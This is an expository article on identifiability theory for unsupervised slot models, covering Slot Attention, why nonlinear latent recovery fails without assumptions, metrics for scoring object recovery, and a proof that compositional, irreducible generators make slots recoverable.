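# Identifiability theory for slot models: when unsupervised learning provably recovers objects

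## Slots, image generators and why recovery needs assumptions

A slot model is a neural network that turns an image into a small set of vectors, called slots, each meant to hold the properties of one object, such as its position, size and colour. The network is trained on unlabelled images, and usually its only task is to rebuild each image from its slots. This often separates the objects well in simple scenes, and for some years no one could say why. Identifiability theory for slot models tries to explain it by finding conditions on the images and the network under which a model that rebuilds its images perfectly must also have separated the objects. Statisticians have proved results of this kind about other hidden variables since the 1950s, and *Provably Learning Object-Centric Representations* (Brady, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2023) proved the first one about objects.

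### How a slot model works

Slot models are built on the autoencoder, a pair of networks. The encoder compresses an image into a code, the decoder turns the code back into an image, and training adjusts both networks to reduce the difference between the two images. In a slot model, the code consists of K vectors of equal length, and the designer chooses K.

The best-known encoder is Slot Attention, introduced by Locatello, Weissenborn and colleagues (2020) in *Object-Centric Learning with Slot Attention*. A convolutional network first turns the image into a grid of feature vectors, each tagged with its position. The slots start as random draws from one shared Gaussian distribution. In each round, the module scores every slot against every feature and applies a softmax, which turns the scores for each feature into positive weights that sum to one across the slots. If one slot takes 90 per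 cent of a feature, only 10 per cent remains for the others, so the slots compete for parts of the image. Each slot then receives the mean of the features, weighted by its share of each, and a small recurrent network shared by all slots uses that mean to update the slot. Locatello and colleagues trained with three such rounds. Because the slots differ only in their random starting values, any slot can end up with any object, and the order of the slots has no meaning.

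On CLEVR6, a collection of rendered scenes with up to six simple solids, Slot Attention's grouping of object pixels scored 98.8, where 100 is perfect agreement with the true grouping. Replacing Slot Attention with an ordinary feed-forward network lowered the score to 60.4.

The competition takes place in the encoder, but *Simple Unsupervised Object-Centric Learning for Complex and Naturalistic Videos*, a 2022 paper on slots in video, argues that the emergence of objects depends strongly on the decoder. Two designs are common. A mixture decoder draws each slot separately and blends the results. In the version that Locatello and colleagues used, the decoder copies the slot vector to every cell of a grid, adds the cell's position, and runs a convolutional network that outputs a colour and a mask score for each pixel. A softmax across slots turns the scores into masks, and the final image is

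x̂ᵢ = Σₙ πₙᵢ μₙᵢ

where μₙᵢ is the colour that slot n proposes for pixel i and πₙᵢ is its share of that pixel.

The other design uses a Transformer. *Illiterate DALL-E Learns to Compose* (Singh, Deng and Ahn, 2021) first converts the image into a grid of discrete tokens, one per patch. A Transformer then predicts the tokens one at a time from all the slots and the earlier tokens, so any slot can influence any part of the picture. When the researchers recombined slots from different CLEVR images into new scenes, human judges preferred the Transformer's pictures about 85 per cent of the time. But its reconstructions of existing CLEVR images were less accurate, pixel by pixel, than the mixture decoder's.

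Singh and colleagues also describe a dilemma in the mixture design. A weak per-slot decoder can draw only a small, regular-looking region, which pushes each slot towards one object but blurs the details. A stronger decoder sharpens the details but may let a single slot draw the whole image. So the model found objects partly because its decoder was weak, and this weakness amounts to an unstated assumption about how images are put together.

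Many newer models reconstruct the features of a pretrained vision network instead of raw pixels. *MUFASA* (2026) credits this change with extending Slot Attention to complex real-world scenes. SlotContrast, a video model described in *Better Slots, Better Worlds* (2026), also adds a training term that keeps slots consistent from frame to frame. The reconstruction argument below is the same for pixels and features.

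### The generator behind the images

To ask whether the slots are right, one needs something for them to be right about. The theory supplies it by assuming that every image comes from hidden, or latent, variables:

x = f(z), with z = (z₁, …, z_K)

Here x is the list of pixel values, z_k is a vector of the properties of object k, and f is the generator, an unknown function that represents the effect of the scene's lighting and camera. The values of z follow a probability distribution that is also unknown.

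If a picture shows a red ball on the left and a blue ball on the right, and each can move only up and down, then z₁ and z₂ are the heights of the two balls. A 64 by 64 pixel colour image contains 12,288 numbers, and the two heights determine all of them.

The theorems usually require f to be a diffeomorphism, meaning it is invertible, with both f and its inverse smooth. Different heights must give different images, and a small change in the heights must go with a small change in the image, and vice versa. The pictures of the two balls form a two-dimensional surface inside the 12,288-dimensional space of pixel arrays. f only has to be invertible onto that surface, so it need not reach every possible array.

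The Jacobian of f is the table of its first derivatives, ∂xᵢ/∂zⱼ, with a row for each pixel value and a column for each latent variable. It shows how strongly each pixel value responds to a small change in each variable. For the two balls, it has 12,288 rows and two columns. Most rows are zero because moving a ball slightly does not change the empty background. A row for a pixel on the rim of the red ball is nonzero in the first column and zero in the second. The Jacobian depends on the scene, so moving the red ball changes which rows are nonzero.

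The support is the set of latent values that can occur. *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction* (Squires and Ravikumar, 2026) defines it formally as the smallest closed set outside which the probability is zero. If the training images never show both balls near the top, that corner of the square of possible heights lies outside the support.

### The same images from a different code

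Suppose now that training goes perfectly and the model rebuilds every image without error. Lachapelle, Mahajan and colleagues (2023), in *Additive Decoders for Latent Variables Identification and Cartesian-Product Extrapolation*, show in one line why this proves so little. Let v be any invertible function from the latent space to itself. Replace the code z by v⁻¹(z), and replace the decoder f by f∘v, which applies v first and f second. Then

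f(v(v⁻¹(z))) = f(z) = x

for every z. The two models agree on every image, so no quantity of images can tell them apart.

With the balls, let the new code be the pair of heights rotated by 45 degrees:

ẑ₁ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and ẑ₂ = (z₂ − z₁)/√2

Apart from scale, the first number is now the average height of the balls and the second is the gap between them. If the red ball is at height 3 and the blue one is at height 1, the code is (2.83, −1.41). The new decoder computes (ẑ₁ − ẑ₂)/√2 = 3 and (ẑ₁ + ẑ₂)/√2 = 1, and draws the right picture. If the red ball then rises to 4, the code becomes (3.54, −2.12), so both entries change although only one object moved. Conversely, adding 1 to ẑ₁ alone raises both balls by 0.71.

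Statisticians call a model identifiable if no two different settings of its unknowns produce the same distribution of data. *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* (Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti, 2023) gives a simulated coin as an example of a model that is not identifiable. The computer draws a number from a Gaussian with mean μ and standard deviation σ and reports heads if the number is at least zero. The chance of heads depends only on the ratio μ/σ, so a mean of 1 with a standard deviation of 1 gives the same coin as a mean of 2 with a standard deviation of 2, and no number of tosses can distinguish the two settings. Better optimisation would not help, because the problem is in the model itself.

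The problem also has practical consequences outside slot models. Squires and Ravikumar give the example of sparse autoencoders, which extract supposedly meaningful concepts from the internal activity of other networks. Two runs on the same data with different random seeds can yield very different concepts, and then the same edit to a concept changes the network differently depending on the run.

### Why independence does not rescue the nonlinear case

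An obvious repair is to require the entries of the code to be statistically independent. Suppose the two balls move independently, each with a height spread evenly between 0 and 1. Their average height and the gap between their heights are then dependent, because if the average is close to 1, both balls are near the top and the gap must be small. A test for independence would therefore reject the rotated code.

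This idea works for linear generators and is the basis of independent component analysis (ICA). If f is linear and invertible and the latents are independent and non-Gaussian, the data determine the latents up to order and scale. Recovery fails for Gaussian latents because a round Gaussian distribution looks the same after any rotation.

For nonlinear generators the idea fails, whether or not the latents are Gaussian. Hyvärinen and colleagues explain the failure with a construction that Darmois published in 1952. It starts with any quantity computed from the image, such as the average height of the balls. It then ranks all scenes with the same average height by the gap between the balls and records each scene's percentile. That percentile is spread evenly between 0 and 1 whatever the average height is, so the two numbers are independent. Together they also determine the scene. Average height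 and gap percentile are therefore a valid pair of independent latents, as is the pair built from almost any other starting quantity. Stretching each number can even make its distribution match that of a true height.

Hyvärinen and Pajunen generalized this in *On existence and uniqueness of solutions in nonlinear independent component analysis* (1998). They showed that if nothing limits the mixing function, there are always infinitely many solutions, and one can construct whole families of them. In *Publications*, an annotated list, Hyvärinen describes the solution in their fuller 1999 journal paper as "highly non-unique" when the data have no temporal structure. That paper also proposed severely restricting the nonlinearity to avoid this problem.

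Locatello, Bauer and colleagues gave a version aimed at modern neural networks in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2018; conference version 2019). They proved that if a latent vector has at least two entries and its density is a product of one density per entry, then infinitely many invertible functions leave its distribution unchanged while making every new entry depend on every old one.

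The proof modifies the 45-degree rotation so that it preserves the distribution of heights. It replaces each height with its percentile, then converts each percentile into the matching value of a standard Gaussian. Over all scenes, these values form a round Gaussian cloud, so rotating them doesn't change their distribution. After the rotation, the proof reverses the first two steps. For balls at heights 0.9 and 0.5, the Gaussian values are 1.28 and 0, the rotation gives 0.91 and −0.91, and the new code is (0.82, 0.18). Over all scenes, the entries of this code are evenly spread and independent, like the true heights, yet each entry depends on the heights of both balls.

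Locatello and colleagues leave open the possibility that the task can be solved, since real images may have structure that a suitable model can exploit. They argue that this requires assumptions about the model, so that it settles on particular solutions, and about the data, so that those solutions are the true ones. They also trained more than 12,000 models, using six methods on seven datasets. The random seed and the tuning mattered more than the choice of method, and they found no way to pick out the good models without labels. Those networks had no slots and were meant to recover single factors such as the size of a shape, so the experiments provide little direct evidence about Slot Attention. The theorem still applies to models with slots, because a function that mixes every entry of the code also mixes every slot.

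### Two ways out

Lachapelle and colleagues divide the remedies into those that restrict the generator, and with it the decoders the learner may use, and those that restrict the distribution of the latents. Both kinds are meant to leave only harmless functions v.

Much of the work on nonlinear ICA restricts the distribution of the latents. If the data form a time series, for example, one can require each latent to be independent of the others at every time lag, which adds many more constraints than independence at a single moment. Hyvärinen and colleagues review proofs that enough temporal structure of this kind makes the latents recoverable. Other proofs use an extra observed variable that shifts the latents' distribution, such as the person or country a measurement came from.

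Most of those results still assume some form of independence, which suits objects poorly. Brady and colleagues give the example of a coffee cup, whose presence makes a table more likely even though the two are separate objects. Suppose the heights of the two balls are jointly Gaussian with equal variance, and the red ball tends to be high when the blue one is. The covariance of the rotated codes is (Var z₂ − Var z₁)/2, which is zero, so the average and the gap are independent while the true heights are not. A learner that requires independent codes will therefore reject the true heights and accept the rotated codes. *On Disentangled Representations Learned From Correlated Data* (2020) shows more generally that when the true factors are correlated, a model that separates them correctly but treats them as independent can never reach the best possible fit to the data.

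Restricting the generator avoids this problem, because a rule about how objects turn into pixels requires no assumption about how often they appear together. Brady and colleagues' theorem allows objects to depend on one another in any way, as long as every combination of latent values remains possible. Existing slot models are also closer to this approach, since they typically train on reconstruction and impose no particular distribution on the slots.

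The true generator and the rotated decoder produce identical images but have different Jacobians. In the true generator, a pixel on the rim of the red ball has the row (a, 0). In the rotated decoder, the same pixel has the row (a/√2, −a/√2), because its colour depends on both codes. A rule that lets each pixel depend on only one slot at a time would therefore exclude the rotated decoder.

The rule must hold for real scenes and be strict enough to exclude wrong answers, but it can easily be too strict. Hyvärinen and colleagues show that if the Jacobian of a smooth f with as many outputs as inputs must be an orthogonal matrix everywhere, f can only be a rotation or reflection plus a shift, which excludes every nonlinear generator. Even a good rule leaves some ambiguity, because an image doesn't determine whether the red ball belongs in the first slot or the second, or whether its height is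 in centimetres or inches. The theorems therefore guarantee recovery only up to the order of the slots and an invertible recoding of each slot.

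## What counts as recovering an object, and how it is measured

Brady and colleagues gave this kind of recovery an exact definition, which they call slot identifiability. A scene with true slots z = (z₁, …, z_K) becomes an image f(z), and the encoder ĝ turns the image into learned slots ẑ = ĝ(f(z)). The encoder slot-identifies z if every true slot k has exactly one learned slot j and a diffeomorphism h_k such that

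ẑⱼ = h_k(z_k) for all z

Only z_k appears on the right, so slot j must stay the same when any other object changes. Because h_k is invertible, slot j must also contain all the information about object k. The rotated code for the two balls fails this test because both of its entries change when either ball moves.

The definition fixes the partner j once for all scenes, so if slot 1 holds the red ball in one image, it must hold it in every image. The proof of Brady and colleagues' theorem shows why the order of the slots can't change between scenes. The order has to vary continuously with the scene, and since there are only finitely many orders, it must stay constant. This argument needs the possible scenes to form one connected set. Lachapelle and colleagues show that if this set splits into separate pieces, the order can differ between pieces.

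Slot Attention keeps no such fixed order, because its slots start from random draws. Many image generators also produce the same image when two slots swap contents, so f is not invertible. Brady and colleagues say their theorem doesn't yet cover this case. In practice, researchers let the order vary between images and find the best order for each one before scoring a model.

Brady, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2024), in *Interaction Asymmetry*, state the same idea through the learned decoder f̂:

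f̂(h₁(z_π(1)), …, h_K(z_π(K))) = f(z)

Here π is an ordering of the slots. Given suitably recoded true slots, the decoder must produce the true image. This version is about how the decoder uses the slots, while the 2023 version is about what the encoder puts into them. One can hold without the other when a slot has more capacity than its object needs.

### What stays unknown inside a slot

Lachapelle and colleagues illustrate the remaining freedom with two balls that move in a plane, so that each true slot holds a pair of coordinates (x, y). A learned slot may hold (x, y), (x + y, x − y), or (x, y + x²). All three are invertible recodings that satisfy the definition. In the last one, the second number changes when the ball moves sideways, so a researcher who sees that number rise can't conclude that the ball has gone up.

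The recoding can also differ from slot to slot. *Evaluating Disentanglement of Structured Representations* (Dang-Nhu, 2021) lists three properties one might want from slots: objects and slots match one to one, the properties of an object stay separate inside its slot, and a given property sits in the same place in every slot. Slot identifiability guarantees only the one-to-one match. For example, the third number could follow colour in one slot and a mixture of size and position in another.

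Nonlinear ICA usually has a stricter goal, which is to recover each latent variable separately, up to order and a recoding of each one. The two goals coincide when every object has only one latent variable, as with balls that move only up and down. Otherwise, Brady and colleagues consider the stricter goal wrong for objects, because the point is to find which latent variables belong to the same object.

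The unknown recoding matters only for some uses. *The Third Pillar of Causal Analysis?* (Yao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) considers the average effect of a treatment on an outcome. If either is a latent variable that the model recovers only up to a nonlinear recoding, an analyst cannot compute that effect without further information, because the variable's units are unknown. But mutual information, which measures how strongly two variables depend on each other, has the same value after any invertible recoding. A recoded variable is also enough when the analyst only needs to adjust for it as a common cause of treatment and outcome.

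### Correct masks with mixed slots

A segmentation assigns each pixel to an object. Its masks show which slot draws which pixels, and people can check them by eye. The masks don't show what else a slot contains, so a correct segmentation doesn't prove that the slots are right.

The theorem of Brady and colleagues assumes that the learned slots have exactly as many dimensions as the true ones. In their image experiments, five factors described each object, but each slot had 16 dimensions. The spare dimensions can hold information about a second object, and if the decoder ignores them, this information changes neither the image nor the masks. Brady and colleagues suggest this is why slot models with oversized slots still segment well. In all three slot models they tested, slots carried some information about a second object.

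The mismatch also occurs in the other direction. Dang-Nhu trained a predictor of object properties on the slots of three older models, MONet, GENESIS and IODINE, and measured how far each slot's predictive value was concentrated on one object. On Multi-dSprites, a set of images with flat coloured shapes, this latent measure was negatively correlated with the usual segmentation score across the trained models, so selecting models by their masks would have selected some of the worse representations. IODINE separated the objects well in its slots but had a poor segmentation score, which is higher when masks are sharp. When Dang-Nhu removed the training term that regularises the latent space, separation between slots fell while the segmentation score tended to rise.

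### Predicting the objects from the slots

The slot identifiability score of Brady and colleagues tests the 2023 definition fairly directly. A nonlinear regression is first trained to predict each true slot from each learned slot. Its R² is the share of the variance in the true values that the predictions account for, where 1 means perfect prediction and 0 means no better than always guessing the mean. The Hungarian algorithm, a standard pairing method, then matches learned slots to objects to maximize the total R². S₁ is the mean R² of the matched pairs. S₂ measures leakage and is the mean, across learned slots, of each slot's highest R² with any object other than its match. The score is S₁ − S₂.

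Take two objects and the following invented values of R²:

| | Object A | Object B |
|---|---|---|
| Slot 1 | 0.98 | 0.10 |
| Slot 2 | 0.40 | 0.95 |

Slot 1 is matched to A and slot 2 to B. The differences are 0.98 − 0.10 = 0.88 and 0.95 − 0.40 = 0.55, so the score is (0.88 + 0.55)/2 = 0.715. The segmentation may still be perfect if the decoder ignores the information about A in slot 2. Two slots that contain no information about each other's objects could also score 0.715 if they predict their own with an R² of only 0.715. Looking at S₁ and S₂ separately distinguishes the two cases, since they are 0.965 and 0.25 in this example but would be 0.715 and 0 in the other.

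On images, the changing slot order complicates the procedure. Brady and colleagues train a five-layer network as the regression and, for each image, keep the pairing of slots and objects with the lowest prediction error. Because the procedure can choose a convenient pairing for every image, S₂ can exceed zero even for perfect slots. To correct for this, they run the same procedure on the true latents, call the resulting leakage S₂ᵍᵗ, and compute

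S = (S₁ − S₂ᵍᵗ)/(1 − S₂ᵍᵗ) − max((S₂ − S₂ᵍᵗ)/(1 − S₂ᵍᵗ), 0)

If S₂ᵍᵗ were 0.10 in the invented example, the score would rise from 0.715 to 0.961 − 0.167 = 0.794.

Even so, the matching can be fragile. In *Interaction Asymmetry*, Brady and colleagues report that the score gave inconsistent results on CLEVR6, and they suspect unstable matching. An experiment by Dang-Nhu, which compared two matching algorithms, makes this plausible. One alternated between fitting a predictor and choosing, for each image, the slot order that best suited the predictor. The other chose the order by comparing masks. On Multi-dSprites, the two algorithms chose exactly the same order in only 62 per cent of cases, although chance agreement would be below 1 per cent.

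The Latent Matching Score of Lachapelle and colleagues is simpler. It also builds a table of how well each learned slot predicts each true slot, then takes the mean over the best one-to-one matching:

LMS = max over π of (1/K) Σₖ s(k, π(k))

where s(k, j) is the quality of the prediction of true slot k from learned slot j. When each slot is a single number, Lachapelle and colleagues use the Spearman correlation, which compares ranks and so isn't affected by a monotone recoding. For larger slots, they use the R² of a regression tree with at most ten levels. Some decoders come with no division of the code into slots, and for those they try every division into blocks of the right size and report the best result.

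This score does not penalise leakage, so the invented example gets 0.965. That was less of a problem in Lachapelle and colleagues' experiments, where the code had exactly as many dimensions as the ground truth. If two learned numbers smoothly determine both coordinates of one ball, they cannot also encode the other ball's position. This argument does not hold for 16-dimensional slots.

Both scores depend on the regression behind them. Suppose a ball's height is spread evenly between −1 and 1 and the slot stores the height cubed. This code is one-to-one, but a linear regression reaches an R² of only 0.84, while the Spearman correlation is 1. *Slot Contrastive Networks* (2020), an early paper, used linear regressions to score how many slots encode an object and how many objects a slot encodes. A weak regression can make good slots look bad and can also hide leakage. A very flexible one may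 overfit when there are few test images, so Brady and colleagues recommend cross-validation and early stopping.

### When the objects depend on each other

Statistical dependence between objects causes a deeper problem, because a slot that encodes only one object can also score highly for another. In one of Lachapelle and colleagues' datasets, the position of the first ball determines whether the second appears in the top-left or the bottom-right quadrant. The sampling rule implies that the first ball's position alone predicts each coordinate of the second with an R² of about 0.74, if we ignore the exclusion of images in which the balls overlap. An ordinary decoder, which draws the whole image from all latents at once, had a Latent Matching Score of 53.9 per cent with independent positions and 78.1 per cent on this dataset, and the dependence could account for much of the difference.

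Dependence between objects also makes the leakage term, S₂, unreliable. A slot that holds only the first ball would predict the second fairly well, and S₂ would wrongly count that as leakage. Brady and colleagues therefore drop S₂ when the slots are dependent and report only S₁. This is awkward because their theorem is meant to hold for dependent objects, and S₁ can't be used to tell whether a slot mixes them.

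Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026), in *Who Guards the Guardians?*, studied such failures with hand-constructed codes, so that no fault in training could explain a bad score. When the latents were strongly correlated, the mean correlation coefficient, the standard score in nonlinear ICA, reached 0.97 for codes that mixed them. It also rose for random codes unrelated to the data when the code had many dimensions and the sample was small. R² was robust in both tests, but it was computed by predicting each latent from the whole code. A slot score uses R² between single slots and single objects, so correlation between latents can again distort the result.

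Yao and colleagues offer a test that takes dependence into account. For each learned variable and each true variable, it checks whether the two are still related once all the other true variables are known. Suppose slot 2 should hold only the height of ball B. Among scenes where B has the same height, slot 2 should not vary with the height of ball A, however strongly the two heights are correlated overall. Their score, T-MEX, counts the pairs for which the test result differs from what the theory predicts, so lower is better. The score depends on the quality of the statistical test, and they define it for true variables that are single numbers, so applying it to whole objects would require grouping the latents first.

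All of these scores need the true latents, which normally limits them to simulated scenes.

### Comparing masks

The Adjusted Rand Index (ARI) needs only the true masks. It is the measure behind the 98.8 that Slot Attention reached on CLEVR6. The index looks at pairs of pixels and asks whether the model puts two pixels together when they belong to the same object. *Disentangled Representation Learning via Modular Compositional Bias* (2025) gives the formula for object pixels:

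ARI = (Σᵢⱼ C(nᵢⱼ, 2) − E) / (½[Σᵢ C(aᵢ, 2) + Σⱼ C(bⱼ, 2)] − E)

E = Σᵢ C(aᵢ, 2) · Σⱼ C(bⱼ, 2) / C(n, 2)

The number of pairs among m pixels is C(m, 2) = m(m − 1)/2. Object i has aᵢ pixels, segment j has bⱼ, and they share nᵢⱼ. The total number of pixels is n. E is the number of shared pairs expected by chance, so random grouping scores about 0 and perfect grouping scores 1.

Suppose object A has six pixels and object B has four, and the model puts one pixel of A into B's segment. Of the image's 45 pairs of pixels, 21 lie within a single object, 20 lie within a single segment, and 10 + 6 = 16 do both. The number expected to do both by chance is 21 × 20/45 = 9.33, so the adjusted Rand index is (16 − 9.33)/(20.5 − 9.33) = 0.60, where 20.5 is the mean of 21 and 20. In an image this small, one misplaced pixel is enough to lower the index from 1 to 0.60.

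Most slot papers report foreground ARI, which leaves out background pixels. *Steering Training Trajectories in Diffusion Representation Learning* (2026) points out that this measure doesn't penalise errors that affect only the background, so a mask that spills far beyond its object into the background can still score 1. *Dual-State Slot Attention* (2026) warns that degenerate predictions can score well on any single segmentation measure. In its example of an object broken into too many segments, foreground ARI fell to 0.455, while two mask-overlap measures fell further, to 0.381.

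The index also requires the model to assign each pixel to one slot. Researchers usually choose the slot with the largest attention score or decoder mask value. In *Interaction Asymmetry*, Brady and colleagues object that these quantities differ between architectures, which makes models hard to compare, and that attention is only indirectly related to the pixels a slot encodes.

### Masks from the decoder's derivatives

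An alternative metric, J-ARI, uses the Jacobian of the learned decoder. For each pixel and each slot, it adds up the absolute derivatives of the pixel with respect to the slot's entries. It then assigns the pixel to the slot with the largest sum and computes the ARI from the resulting masks. This works for any autoencoder with a differentiable decoder, with or without Slot Attention. The derivatives directly show which pixels each slot controls, provided that the encoder and decoder invert each other.

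J-ARI depends only on which slot has the most influence on each pixel, so Brady and colleagues add the Jacobian Interaction Score (JIS), which also measures how dominant that slot is. It normalises the sums across slots, takes the largest value at each pixel, and averages over pixels. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that one slot has 98 per cent of the influence on every pixel of an object in one model and 55 per cent in another. Both models produce the same masks and J-ARI, but each of those pixels contributes 0.98 to the JIS average in the first model and 0.55 in the second. In practice, the two scores can differ widely. On CLEVR6, Slot Attention with a Transformer decoder had a J-ARI of 95.4 per cent and a JIS of 63.1 per cent.

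A JIS of 1 is not always the right target, because objects in CLEVR6 cast shadows and reflect one another, so some pixels depend on two objects. Brady and colleagues therefore want the score on CLEVR6 to be as high as possible without loss of invertibility. JIS also doesn't measure whether the slots match the true objects. A model that draws the whole scene from one slot gets a JIS of 1, and the failure would show up only in its J-ARI score.

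Both scores also depend on the scale of the numbers a slot stores. If two slots influence a pixel with strengths 3 and 1, the pixel is assigned to the first. If the second slot instead stored the same information in numbers one tenth as large, the pixel's derivatives with respect to that slot would grow tenfold. The strengths would become 3 and 10, and the pixel would be assigned to the second slot, even though such a rescaling doesn't affect recovery under the definition. The problem disappears when only one slot affects each pixel, because an influence of zero stays zero under any rescaling, but trained models rarely meet this condition.

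Neither J-ARI nor JIS can detect information that the decoder does not use, because the decoder's derivatives with respect to that information are zero. The slots in the first invented example could have a J-ARI and a JIS of 1 and still have a slot identifiability score of 0.715. This doesn't matter to someone who edits slot 2 and decodes the result, because only object B will change, but a classifier trained on slot 2 may respond to object A.

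## Compositional generators: each pixel depends on one object

The rotated code for the two balls reproduces every image, but its decoder makes a single pixel depend on both slots. Brady and colleagues' 2023 theorem relies on this difference. It assumes that in the true generator each pixel depends on at most one object, and that no object divides into parts that share nothing. If a model reconstructs every image and each pixel in its decoder also depends on at most one slot, then each slot must represent exactly one object.

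### The pixels that belong to a slot

Suppose a scene has K objects with M latent variables each. For every slot k, the theory collects the pixels that would change if object k changed slightly:

I_k(z) = {n : ∂fₙ/∂z_k ≠ 0 at z}

For a red ball that can only move, this set is its rim. If the ball's colour can also vary, the set is the whole ball. Pixels of a fixed background don't belong to any object's set.

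A generator is compositional if these sets never overlap:

I_k(z) ∩ I_j(z) = ∅ for every scene z and all k ≠ j

Each row of the Jacobian then has nonzero entries for at most one slot, and sorting the rows by slot produces one block per object. The sorting can differ between scenes because the set of pixels that depends on each slot changes as the objects move. Brady and colleagues contrast this with earlier identifiability results, which assumed a fixed pattern of zeros.

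The theorem also assumes that every combination of latent values can occur, so compositionality limits each pixel to responding to the same single object across all scenes. Suppose a pixel responds to the red ball when that ball is at height 2. Under compositionality, the pixel doesn't respond to the blue ball there, so moving the blue ball changes neither the pixel nor its response to the red ball. The pixel therefore responds to the red ball at height 2 wherever the blue ball is. If the pixel also responded to the blue ball at height 5, it would do so wherever the red ball was. It would then respond to both balls when the red ball is at 2 and the blue ball is at 5, which compositionality forbids. Two balls can satisfy compositionality if they move in separate columns, but not if they can reach the same spot.

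The smallest useful example has two slots with one number each and an image of four pixels:

x = (z₁, 2z₁, z₂, 3z₂)

Pixels 1 and 2 belong to the first slot and pixels 3 and 4 to the second, so this generator is compositional.

### Objects that cannot be split

Compositionality means that each pixel depends on at most one slot, but a single slot could still generate both a cup and a spoon. The theory therefore needs a test of whether a slot's pixels belong to the same object. Statistical dependence is a poor test because it would also group a cup with the table it usually stands on.

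Brady and colleagues based their test on an idea from causality research, that nature consists of separate mechanisms which don't inform or influence one another. An existing formal version of this idea uses Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given output. No algorithm can compute this length. Brady and colleagues replaced it with the rank of a matrix, the largest number of rows that can be chosen so that none is a weighted sum of the others.

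The mechanism of slot k is the part of the Jacobian with the rows for I_k(z), and a sub-mechanism contains the rows for only some of those pixels. Write J_S for the rows that belong to a group S of pixels. Its rank measures how much latent information goes into drawing the group. Two groups are independent if

rank J_{S₁∪S₂} = rank J_{S₁} + rank J_{S₂}

and dependent if the left side is smaller. It can never be larger, as Wiedemer, Brady and colleagues (2023) note in *Provable Compositional Generalization for Object-Centric Learning*. In other words, two groups are dependent when there is some quantity whose small changes one could read from either group alone.

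A generator is irreducible if, in every scene, any two non-empty groups formed by splitting an object's pixels are dependent. In the four-pixel example, the first object can only be split into pixel 1 and pixel 2. Each has rank 1, and together they also have rank 1, because the row of pixel 2 is twice the row of pixel 1. The joint rank is less than 1 + 1, so the two pixels are dependent, and either one shows how z₁ has changed. The same holds for pixels 3 and 4. Pixels 1 and 3 together have rank 2, which equals 1 + 1, so they are independent, as expected for pixels of different objects.

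The test can also detect a split that isn't visible in the individual latent variables. Suppose one slot holds a and b and draws the pixels

(a + b, 2(a + b), a − b, 3(a − b))

Both variables affect every pixel, but the object is reducible because the first two pixels have rank 1, the last two have rank 1, and all four together have rank 2. If the slot stored u = a + b and v = a − b instead, u would control the first pair and v the second. *Interaction Asymmetry* (Brady et al.) proves that, in general, a compositional generator is irreducible exactly when no invertible linear change of a slot's variables splits them into two groups that affect different pixels.

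### Theorem 1 and its proof

Brady and colleagues assume that f is a compositional, irreducible diffeomorphism. They prove that an encoder ĝ slot-identifies z if it is a diffeomorphism into a latent space with the same number of slots, each with the same number of dimensions, and its inverse, the decoder f̂, is compositional.

The proof counts how much latent information each group of pixels needs. Let h = ĝ∘f be the map from the true slots to the learned ones. The decoder rebuilds every image, so f(z) = f̂(h(z)). By the chain rule, every group S of pixels satisfies

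J_S f(z) = J_S f̂(ẑ) · J h(z)

The Jacobian of h is invertible, and multiplying a matrix by an invertible one doesn't change its rank. The Jacobian rows for any group of pixels therefore have the same rank in the true generator as in the learned decoder.

Two facts about ranks hold for both functions, because both are compositional and invertible. First, if two groups of pixels belong to different slots, the rank of the combined group is the sum of their ranks, since their nonzero entries lie in different columns. Second, the pixels of one slot together have rank M. Their rank can't be higher, because the slot has only M columns, or lower, because the ranks of the K slots must sum to KM for the function to be invertible.

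Suppose that the learned decoder draws some of object A's pixels from slot 1 and the rest from other slots. In the learned decoder, the ranks of these two groups add up to the rank of the whole object, which is M. In the true generator, irreducibility makes the same sum larger than M. The ranks must be the same in both, so this split is impossible, and each object's pixels come from a single learned slot.

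One learned slot can't generate two objects either. The Jacobian of the two objects' pixels has rank 2M in the true generator, but a slot with M numbers can only give it a rank of at most M. With K objects and K slots, each slot therefore generates exactly one object.

We still have to show that slot 1, which draws object A, contains no information about object B. Moving B leaves the pixels of A unchanged. Those pixels have rank M, so changing slot 1 slightly in any direction would alter at least one of them. Slot 1 therefore doesn't change when B moves.

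The argument so far applies to one scene at a time. By the earlier continuity argument, the matching between slots and objects can't switch from scene to scene. To compare two distant scenes in which A is the same and everything else differs, Wiedemer and colleagues follow the straight line between them in latent space. Along this line, slot 1 changes only when A does, and A stays fixed, so slot 1 has the same value at both ends. Slot 1 is therefore a function of A alone, and this function is invertible because h is.

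### What goes wrong without each premise

If the encoder could lose information, a decoder that outputs the same grey image for every code would count as compositional, since none of its pixels depends on any slot.

The sizes of the slots matter for a similar reason. In the four-pixel example, suppose each learned slot holds two numbers instead of one. The first slot can then store both z₁ and z₂ and generate the whole image, while the second stays empty. Reconstruction is perfect and no pixel depends on two slots, but the model has not separated the objects. The proof excludes this case only because a slot of the correct size has no room for a second object.

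Irreducibility excludes a less obvious failure. Take two objects with latent variables (a, b) and (c, d), and let the generator draw them as

(a, 2a, b, 3b) and (c, 2c, d, 3d)

A model can store (a, c) in its first slot and (b, d) in its second. The first slot then controls pixels 1, 2, 5 and 6, and the second controls pixels 3, 4, 7 and 8. The encoder is invertible, the slots have the right size and no pixel depends on two slots, yet each slot contains half of each object. Within the first object, the pixels that show a have rank 1, the pixels that show b have rank 1, and together they have rank 2, so the data contain no evidence that a belongs with b rather than with c.

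We can fix this by adding a pixel that shows a + b to the first object and one that shows c + d to the second. The first object's rows now point in three directions, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). Dividing them into independent groups would require two groups of rank 1, which can cover only two directions, so the object is irreducible. The mixed model now fails because the pixel a + b depends on both of its slots.

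But the rank test detects only whether a link exists, not how strong it is. If the extra pixels show a + 0.001b and c + 0.001d, both objects are still irreducible and the theorem still applies. A trained network that made a tiny error in those two pixels could mix the objects without noticeable loss of image quality.

### Why the distribution of scenes doesn't matter

Every step of the proof compares the derivatives of two functions at a single scene, so the proof does not depend on how often that scene occurs or which objects tend to appear together. The rotated decoder for the two balls therefore violates compositionality no matter how strongly the balls' heights are correlated.

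The proof depends on which scenes can occur, because perfect reconstruction on the training distribution does not constrain the model on images outside it. Wiedemer and colleagues relaxed the requirement that every combination of latent values can occur, and proved the theorem for scenes that fill only a convex part of the latent space, meaning that the straight line between any two possible scenes contains only possible scenes. Each object must still take all its possible values somewhere in that part.

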